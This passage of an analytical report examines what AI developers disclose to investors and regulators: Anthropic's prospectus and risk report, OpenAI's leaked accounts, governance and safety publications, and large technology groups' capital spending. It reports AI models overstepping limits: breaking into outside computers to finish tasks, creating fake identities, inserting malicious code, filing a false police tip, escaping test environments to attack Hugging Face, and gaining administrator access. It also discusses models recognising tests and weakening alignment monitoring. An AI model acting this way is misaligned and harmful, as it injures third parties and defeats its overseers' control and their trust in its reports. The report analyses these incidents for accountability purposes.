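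Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both accounts can be true, since a model can break into a stranger's computer to finish its assigned task. But an investor who learned only that the models stuck to their tasks would not learn of the alignment problems that Anthropic's researchers had identified.

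According to Calvin, Anthropic had earlier told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

Two other episodes are harder to connect to the prospectus. In one, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute documented 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities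 and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic did not count this exercise among its four incidents, and Mills does not list it among the prospectus disclosures. Anthropic published its own assessment three days before the public filing, so investors could have found the information there.

In the other episode, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on July 18, 2026. ABC News mentions the tip in photo captions in its story about the prospectus, but does not say that Anthropic disclosed it to investors. The tip could have been serious for the police and anyone it named, but it may have been immaterial in the legal sense, because one false report would hardly affect a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

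### What Anthropic committed to

Anthropic's commitments to investors were modest compared with its warnings. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company will let evaluators work inside it but will not slow down on its own, and that it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Describing a safety policy in a prospectus does not oblige a company to keep it, but the description must be accurate when investors rely on it.

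Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules the company wrote for itself that link stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Rijo found a new risk factor in the November 2 amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would trigger additional safety requirements, although Anthropic can rewrite them. An investor would want to know what the requirements cost and whether they could delay a release.

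Calvin criticized the recent third version of Anthropic's policy for dropping the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary flexibility. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic also revised its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop new biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can improve a threshold, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to the original one.

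Amodei's better defense is the company's record. He pointed to strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, the refusal to sell to companies based in China and the dispute with the Pentagon, and said that these had cost Anthropic business. These decisions are reasonable evidence of the company's intentions, but they do not oblige it to choose the same way again under pressure from public investors and hundreds of billions of dollars of computing commitments.

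### The prospectus beside the risk report

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the severe harms its models could cause and of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers models up to July 15. It assesses three risks: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

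Anthropic described what could go wrong in the prospectus, and argued in the risk report that the chance of catastrophe was acceptably small. It graded each step of that argument. For example, it called unknown misalignment that is both severe and present across most of a model's behavior "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

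A critic can check these grades against the arguments for them. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" judgment with four arguments, and calls the problem "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is therefore stronger than any single argument for it. That is reasonable if the four are largely independent, but much less so if they share a weakness, such as relying on tests that a model can recognize as tests. The prospectus warnings can't be checked this way, because "could" and "may" are compatible with almost any probability.

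METR has reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the first danger, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20, six days before the public prospectus. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

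METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, three days after Anthropic amended its prospectus. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| Risk | Anthropic to investors | Anthropic in its August risk report | METR's view |
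|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models working inside Anthropic | They "could undermine" its research and the training of future models | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Models that hide their behavior | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Strong hidden capabilities are "unlikely", but models may recognize tests more often than the company believes | Not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
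| AI that speeds up AI research | The company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration | Catastrophic risk low | Risk low, but the July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The prospectus and the risk report are consistent about internal use, but METR's reasoning makes the "low" rating less reassuring for a shareholder. If the risk was low in July because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating should hold only until they become capable enough. Anthropic tells investors that it expects rapid gains in capability, so someone who bought shares in November was buying a company whose safety depended increasingly on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

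The prospectus is arguably blunter than the risk report about hidden behavior. It told investors that Anthropic's measurements may get worse, while the risk report lists models' awareness of testing as one limitation of an argument that still reaches a favorable conclusion. If the measurements do get worse, later statements that the company has "found no evidence" of misalignment will be weaker evidence that there is none.

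The widest gap concerns AI research. If the definition in the prospectus and the early warning threshold in METR's review refer to the same test, what Anthropic described as imminent may have happened at least three and a half months earlier. The difference may be one of judgment, since estimating how much AI speeds up research requires guessing how fast the work would have gone without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also looked directly at the acceleration inside the company, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot weigh it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers.

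In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR instead based its agreement on its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model could automate a key field of research.

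Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October misalignment review. METR called the review "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. This is still a weaker check than a financial audit, in which accountants follow established standards and can inspect the underlying records. There are no settled standards for measuring the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that companies do not make the structured claims that an auditor could verify or disprove.

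### Candid or too mild?

Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" about a technology that its creator may struggle to control. A comparison with SpaceX supports her view, since SpaceX's risk factors did not discuss loss of control. Just before asking the public for more than $80 billion, Anthropic described how its models might escape control, disclosed that some had broken into real systems, and admitted that it might become worse at spotting the problem.

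Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite judgment. He objected that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment problems mostly as routine engineering, and plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

Mills compares Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz compares it with what its leaders say they believe. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging whether investors got the company's real view. If Amodei thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, a sentence about unnamed people's concerns understates his position. The prospectus also commits Anthropic to very little. Investors learn that safety measures may fall behind capabilities, but not how far behind they would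 have to fall before the company stopped.

This criticism is fair only up to a point. A prospectus is meant to help people value shares, and its warnings do not have to include a plan. Anthropic's incident disclosures also carry more legal weight than its blog posts, because Section 11 applies to the disclosures.

### What a listed company must say about an unreleased model

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Axios said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Employees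 were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The company had disclosed an unreleased model before. Its August risk report described "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, and said the company had no current plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A decision not to release a model therefore does not prove that the company considers it too dangerous. Investors could read about Model 2 ten weeks before the public prospectus, in a document written for a different purpose. That same week Anthropic said that its most capable models did not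 require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

The legal question for the prospectus is what management knew when it took effect, just before trading began. No item of Regulation S-K requires a company to list its unreleased models, but Anthropic had told investors that new models drive its revenue. If it knew it could not safely release its strongest models, a general warning that safety problems "could" delay products might have been a half-truth. Employees' fears would not be enough to prove that, but test results or a management decision to postpone a release would be much stronger evidence.

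Form 8-K does not oblige a listed company to report that a model has proved hard to control, but two other rules can prompt disclosure. For 25 days after an initial offering of listed shares, dealers must generally make the prospectus available to buyers, so a company normally issues a supplement if the prospectus becomes materially misleading. The Axios report appeared within that period. Nasdaq also tells its listed companies to disclose material information promptly, but lets them wait when they can keep it confidential and disclosure would harm a legitimate business aim. A press leak weakens the case for waiting. Nasdaq enforces this rule itself, and shareholders generally cannot sue over a breach.

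If Anthropic expects safety concerns to hold back releases and materially reduce its revenue, Item 303 will require it to discuss that effect in its first annual report. It could do so without naming a model, describing what the model can do or explaining why Anthropic's staff consider it unsafe.

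## OpenAI: what is known about a developer that has not yet listed

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is close to the size Anthropic was before its listing and has a similar need for compute. Investors valued it at $852 billion by June 2026. But it does not have to publish accounts, risk factors or its main contracts, so outsiders have had to rely on a leak, other companies' filings, an agreement with two state governments and whatever OpenAI chooses to announce.

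### The confidential draft and the reasons for waiting

The draft S-1 that OpenAI announced in June covers broadly the same topics as Anthropic's prospectus, but the public cannot read it. If OpenAI began a roadshow on March 1, 2027, the fifteen-day rule would require it to publish the draft, along with any earlier drafts, by February 14. No rule sets a date for a roadshow, so OpenAI could keep revising the draft or withdraw it without ever publishing it.

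A private company generally also has to report regularly, even if it has not sold shares to the public, once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Employees who received their shares as pay usually do not count toward these limits, so a large company can more easily stay below them.

OpenAI's leaders have given several reasons for waiting to go public. In June, Altman told staff that self-improving AI could change the world in surprising ways, and that "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner. She also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility on timing, according to *OpenAI will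 go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). In September Altman cited safety, saying that OpenAI still had to finish alignment work and promote cooperation between companies and governments. Asked again on November 18, he gave no date, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026).

Price may matter as much as safety in the timing of OpenAI's listing. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported in June that advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He called anything below a trillion a "nonstarter". Friar was already aiming for 2027 in October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2025). OpenAI had therefore chosen its target year long before Altman gave safety concerns as the reason, though those concerns may be sincere.

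### The leaked accounts

In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. Zitron wrote in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
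| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | |
| Net loss | $8.84 billion | $60.35 billion | |

OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $3.37 the year before. Its operating loss more than doubled, a much smaller increase than the one in Zitron's headline. The headline compares only the part of each year's net loss attributed to OpenAI itself in the accounts, which rose from $5.1 billion to $38.5 billion.

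OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $60.35 billion includes $41.6 billion from revaluing convertible interests and warrants, the same kind of accounting charge that produced most of Anthropic's loss. Without it, the net loss would have been about $18.8 billion. The accounts assign $21.8 billion of the full loss to other owners. Zitron describes this step as removing costs and says its meaning is unclear. The split, which does not change what OpenAI spent, is most likely routine. A parent company that includes a partly owned subsidiary in its accounts reports the subsidiary's whole loss and then shows how much belongs to the subsidiary's other investors.

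Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and half of its total spending. Some of this may not be payment for compute, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue. Zitron believes that the $10.6 billion in the research line mostly paid for training, but it could equally include smaller experiments and testing. The newsletter capefearadvisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Microsoft and SoftBank, another large investor, together provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

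OpenAI's gross margin was about 43% in 2025, about half Anthropic's 85% in the first half of 2026, though the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Zitron's article gives past totals but no schedule of future computing commitments. Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion, far more than it had ever spent, so OpenAI's leaked figures may omit its largest obligation. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that it was hard to know what to think of the leak. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its prospectus should generally contain three years of audited results, which would let anyone check the 2025 figures.

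### Working backward from partners' filings

Listed companies that supply or invest in OpenAI must report the parts of those deals that are material to them. They do so very unevenly:

- CoreWeave, a cloud provider, named OpenAI and put its contracts with the company at up to $22.4 billion.
- Oracle reported in June 2025 that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year. It did not name the customer, which press reports later identified as OpenAI.
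- SoftBank reports changes in the value of its stake, which say little about OpenAI's costs.
- Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue, or roughly $281 billion. It did not give a payment schedule for OpenAI's part.

capefearadvisors tried the same method on Anthropic and found 999 SEC filings that named the company between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before it had published one of its own. Most came from investment funds that held its shares. The newsletter also found that a partner may name a developer in a press release and hide the name in its filing. Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced a chip financing deal but wrote only "a customer" in the 8-K. SEC staff can press for more. In May they asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its compute contract with Anthropic as an exhibit.

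The leaked accounts make it possible to test how well such inferences work. Microsoft includes a share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. For July to September 2025, it reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. An outsider could estimate OpenAI's costs from that figure in three steps:

1. Net income is measured after tax. At the 21% federal rate, Microsoft's share of the loss before tax was about $3.9 billion.
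2. Microsoft's stake was about 27% after the restructuring, and 32.5% before recent funding rounds diluted it. Dividing by each percentage gives a quarterly loss for OpenAI of $12.1 billion to $14.5 billion.
3. OpenAI's revenue averaged $3.3 billion a quarter in 2025. Adding this to the loss gives costs of $15.3 billion to $17.8 billion.

The range suggests a margin of error of less than 10% either way. But according to the leaked accounts, OpenAI's costs averaged only $8.5 billion a quarter in 2025, about half the estimate. Costs were probably above average by the third quarter, which would explain part of the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from revaluation charges, which increase the loss that Microsoft shares in but are not spending. The calculation is therefore more useful for estimating OpenAI's net loss, which it does reasonably well, than its computing bill, which it estimates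 poorly. Without the leaked accounts, an outsider could not have known the size of the error.

### What OpenAI says about its own finances

OpenAI announces its fundraising, but ABC News reported that when the company submitted its draft S-1, it had not publicly disclosed its income or when it expected to make a profit. Friar had said in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", including in how it measured revenue. This may make its unpublished internal figures more reliable.

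When executives share numbers, they choose the measure. At the August staff meeting, Friar showed slides of fast growth in run-rate revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. For a growing company, this figure is higher than the past year's revenue, and it leaves out costs. Dina noted that OpenAI's losses had widened sharply in the second quarter, when Anthropic overtook it on revenue. The remarks at that meeting became public only because two people familiar with them spoke to CNBC.

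### The foundation and the attorneys general

Outsiders know much more about who controls OpenAI, because it began as a nonprofit. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California could have opposed OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for a list of commitments, which they published. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

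Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counted twenty concessions. The main ones are:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- When directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
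- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's technology and can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the Delaware attorney general before any significant change in its governance.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal but still considered the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission.

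The main weakness is that the boards of the company and the foundation can overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a requirement for two separate directors, which lets all the others serve on both boards. Directors who approved a model for the company could then be asked to judge their own decision at the foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The foundation also profits when the company's value rises, unlike the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors.

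The committee also enters the decision late and can stop a release only if it learns of a problem in time. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result.

A listing would not by itself end these arrangements. Selling new shares would dilute the foundation's 26% stake but would not affect its right to appoint directors. That right would probably make OpenAI a controlled company, which could use the same Nasdaq exemptions as SpaceX and Anthropic.

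### What OpenAI disclosed about risk in autumn 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

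On September 28, OpenAI published more about how it controls models during training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

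When OpenAI published those guidelines, its own frontier training was on hold. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Work resumed on October 1. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the main points of which appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026):

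- Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.
- Research models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's models test the barriers by trying to escape.
- A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.
- OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

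These details are far more specific than anything SpaceX told investors about testing Grok. OpenAI also acknowledged that a person or a model might still breach its isolated environments. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has since said that the pause hurt its competitive position. It has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time.

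But OpenAI decides which incidents to describe. Its employees can flag an incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders. California's complaint suggests that the public record is incomplete. The state says OpenAI admitted to it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. The state also says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but the public learned of the figure of 80 from a lawsuit rather than from OpenAI's safety publications.

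Rob Bonta, the attorney general who brought the suit, had signed California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI a year earlier. He is suing the foundation as well as the company. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. A private developer can therefore face legal consequences for its safety claims even without public shareholders.

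Some of OpenAI's reporting is also not entirely voluntary. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the severe risks addressed by California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act, which apply to developers whether or not they are listed.

### What a listing would have changed

| Information | How outsiders learned it | If OpenAI had been listed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, costs and losses | Leaked accounts | Required every quarter, with an audit once a year |
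| Payments to Microsoft | Leaked accounts | Required, because Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Future computing commitments | In part, from suppliers' filings | Required if material, in a format OpenAI chooses |
| The foundation's powers | Agreements with two states | Required |
| The September pause | OpenAI's own publication | Required only if material and covered by another rule |
| More than 80 losses of control | California's lawsuit | No general duty to report them |
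| Safety cases and halt times | OpenAI's own publications | Not required |

The clearest gain would have been that investors received regular financial accounts for which the company was legally responsible, instead of one set that a blogger obtained.

A listing would have added much less disclosure about safety. A twelve-day pause in training does not interrupt sales of existing models, so its direct effect on revenue would probably have been immaterial. The reason for the pause could matter more to investors, for example if it meant the next model would be months late.

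The rule most likely to have required a prompt report is the 8-K requirement for material cybersecurity incidents. It covers unauthorized activity on or through a company's own systems that endangers those systems or the data they hold. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition poorly, because most of the harm fell on someone else. But California also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If that is true, a listed OpenAI would have had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident was material and, if so, report it.

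Being listed could also have made OpenAI more guarded. A statement that monitors track all activity by frontier research models is useful to outsiders, but shareholders could quote it in a lawsuit if it proved false and the share price fell. OpenAI's lawyers might have preferred vaguer wording. They might also have advised against saying that a pause had set the company back against competitors, since investors could sell on that news.

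Anthropic's experience is some evidence against this worry. It published its August risk report and its September account of the cybersecurity incidents while SEC staff were reviewing its draft prospectus, a period when lawyers usually urge a company to say as little as possible. But Anthropic sells itself partly on its reputation for safety, so other developers may behave differently, and Anthropic itself has been listed for only a few weeks.

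Altman's argument that OpenAI needs to stay private to work on safety is harder to support. The foundation appoints the directors, so public shareholders could not remove them for pausing a model, and the directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when they make safety decisions. A falling share price could still make it harder to raise money and keep employees. But OpenAI already faces similar pressure from its private investors, who have put in $122 billion this year. It will probably have to ask them for more if it delays the listing.

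## Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta: AI development inside large listed groups

If OpenAI lists, its accounts will mostly cover building and selling AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also train models, but they have other businesses, such as search engines, shops, office software and social networks, and the rules let them combine many of their AI costs with the costs of those businesses. Their filings show how much they spend on data centers and chips, but not what any of their models cost.

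### What the four groups spend

The four groups' capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Group | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Latest annual guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195 billion to $205 billion |
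| Microsoft | About $45 billion (the rest of the total) | | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135 billion to $145 billion |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Amazon's quarterly number includes equipment acquired through finance leases, while its guidance covers cash spending. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its guidance may cover a different twelve months from the others'. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so lower spending can reflect shortage as well as caution. Meta raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026). Alphabet and Amazon have told investors that spending will rise substantially in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely.

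The spending has used up most of the groups' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was $62.4 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, about $9 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had already raised about $49.5 billion from common and preferred shares. Alphabet is one of the world's most profitable companies, yet it now needs outside investors to pay for AI, which gives those investors more reason to ask how their money is spent.

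Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, to $64.6 billion, while its costs rose 68% and its operating income fell 37%. AI accounts for only part of that fall, because Meta also had to pay for billions of dollars in legal settlements (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

### The costs investors cannot see

Google DeepMind, which develops Alphabet's Gemini models, has no separate line in the group's accounts. Alphabet reports two Google segments, Services and Cloud, and groups its other businesses as Other Bets. It puts its centralized AI research, including frontier model development, in a fourth category called "Alphabet-level activities". That category has also included corporate overheads and some legal fines, so a large antitrust penalty can change the total as much as a new research program.

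Even a separate figure for that research would leave out much of what Gemini costs. Alphabet presumably counts the computing cost under Google Services when Gemini helps answer a search query, and under Google Cloud when a business pays to use the model. DeepMind's British subsidiary files its own accounts in the United Kingdom, but these cover only that company, which gets most of its income from other parts of Alphabet. They do not show the full cost of the chips the group uses to train its models.

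The segment rules allow Alphabet not to report DeepMind as a separate segment. A segment must be able to earn revenue, so a laboratory that mainly supplies the rest of its group may not qualify, however much it spends. SpaceX has an AI segment because its management runs AI as a separate business. Alphabet could reorganize in a way that would require a segment for DeepMind, but the rules do not oblige it to do so.

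Investors also cannot tell how much capacity the groups build for their own models and how much they rent to others. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centers. This split does not show how the capacity is used, since the same servers could train Gemini or run a bank's website. Amazon provides a little more detail by reporting capital expenditure for its cloud business, AWS, which was $51.1 billion in the quarter, about 65% of the group's total. But AWS serves Anthropic and many other customers as well as Amazon's own AI teams. Microsoft has not divided its assets among its segments.

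Alphabet could be renting large amounts of computing capacity to other developers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, equal to about a fifth of Alphabet's revenue backlog (contracted sales it has yet to deliver), which was $567.7 billion at the end of September. Alphabet's capital expenditure includes capacity for Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors, so not all of it is investment in Gemini.

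Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its spending covers both its new Muse models and the systems that rank posts and choose advertisements. It told investors that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Investors would need to know the current cost to calculate what that forecast means in dollars.

### Why so much can be immaterial

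Accountants often start by checking whether a sum exceeds 5% of profit, although SEC staff warn against relying on that test alone. A hypothetical $2 billion training run would equal 1.2% of Alphabet's annual operating income, which was about $162 billion at the third-quarter rate of $40.6 billion. The same run would cost more than three times Anthropic's operating loss for that quarter. MiniMax spent far more on training over nine months than it earned in revenue, but that spending would equal about 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue for a single quarter.

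Size has the same effect on purchase commitments. Alphabet's latest quarterly report lists $924.4 billion of them (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), slightly more than Anthropic's $900.9 billion. But Alphabet's total equals less than two years of its revenue at the current rate, while Anthropic's equals about thirteen. Alphabet could survive a mistake that would bankrupt Anthropic, so its investors need less detail about each contract.

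In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) disclosed $20.0 billion of future funding for "a private company", which depends on operational and financial milestones through 2030. The company is almost certainly Anthropic, whose prospectus described an offer from Google of the same size, with the same end date and similar conditions. Alphabet could leave out its partner's name, even though Anthropic had to explain the deal to its own investors.

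A small sum can still be material, for example if it hides a change in trend or a breach of the law. A dangerous model could be material to Alphabet whatever it cost to train, because it might lead to lawsuits or a ban that affected the whole group. A small amount of money is therefore a much better reason to leave out a training bill than to leave out a serious safety problem.

The groups also have a commercial reason to keep training costs private, since competitors could use the figures to judge how efficiently a model was built. The Hong Kong filings weaken this argument somewhat, because MiniMax published its training costs while competing with much richer companies. However, it published a yearly total, from which competitors can learn less than they could from the cost of one model.

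### How long a chip lasts

Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, through depreciation over a useful life that management estimates. Suppose two companies each buy $12 billion of chips. The first expects them to last four years and records $3 billion of depreciation a year. The second expects six years and records $2 billion, so its annual profit is $1 billion higher for the first four years. Both record $12 billion in total, because the second company still has a $2 billion charge in each of the fifth and sixth years, when the first has none. But if the chips become useless after four years, the second company must write off the remaining $4 billion at once.

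The choice of useful life matters more as spending grows. Alphabet generally expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. If nearly all its third-quarter capital expenditure went on technical infrastructure, it spent about $33 billion on this equipment, which would add $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. With a four-year life, the same purchases would add $8.3 billion a year. After four quarters of buying at that pace, the shorter life would make annual depreciation about $11 billion higher, equal to 7% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income.

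Under either assumption, much of the cost has not yet been deducted from profit. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet reported $80.6 billion of capital expenditure and $13.6 billion of depreciation. Some of the difference comes from unfinished data centers and uninstalled servers, because depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use.

The groups have disagreed about how long their equipment will last. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta lengthened the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. Both companies were buying equipment for AI, and their auditors accepted the estimates.

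In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued that AI chips last only two or three years. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, which sells many of the chips, replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years based on actual use, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use.

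Both sides could be partly right. A chip that is too slow to train a frontier model may still serve customers for years. Old chips are also unusually valuable now because compute is scarce, but that may not last once the data centers under construction open. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2025 that advances in technology could change its estimates. Investors could judge the risk better if companies published the age of their chips and the share still in use, but accounting rules require neither.

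### Data centers on someone else's balance sheet

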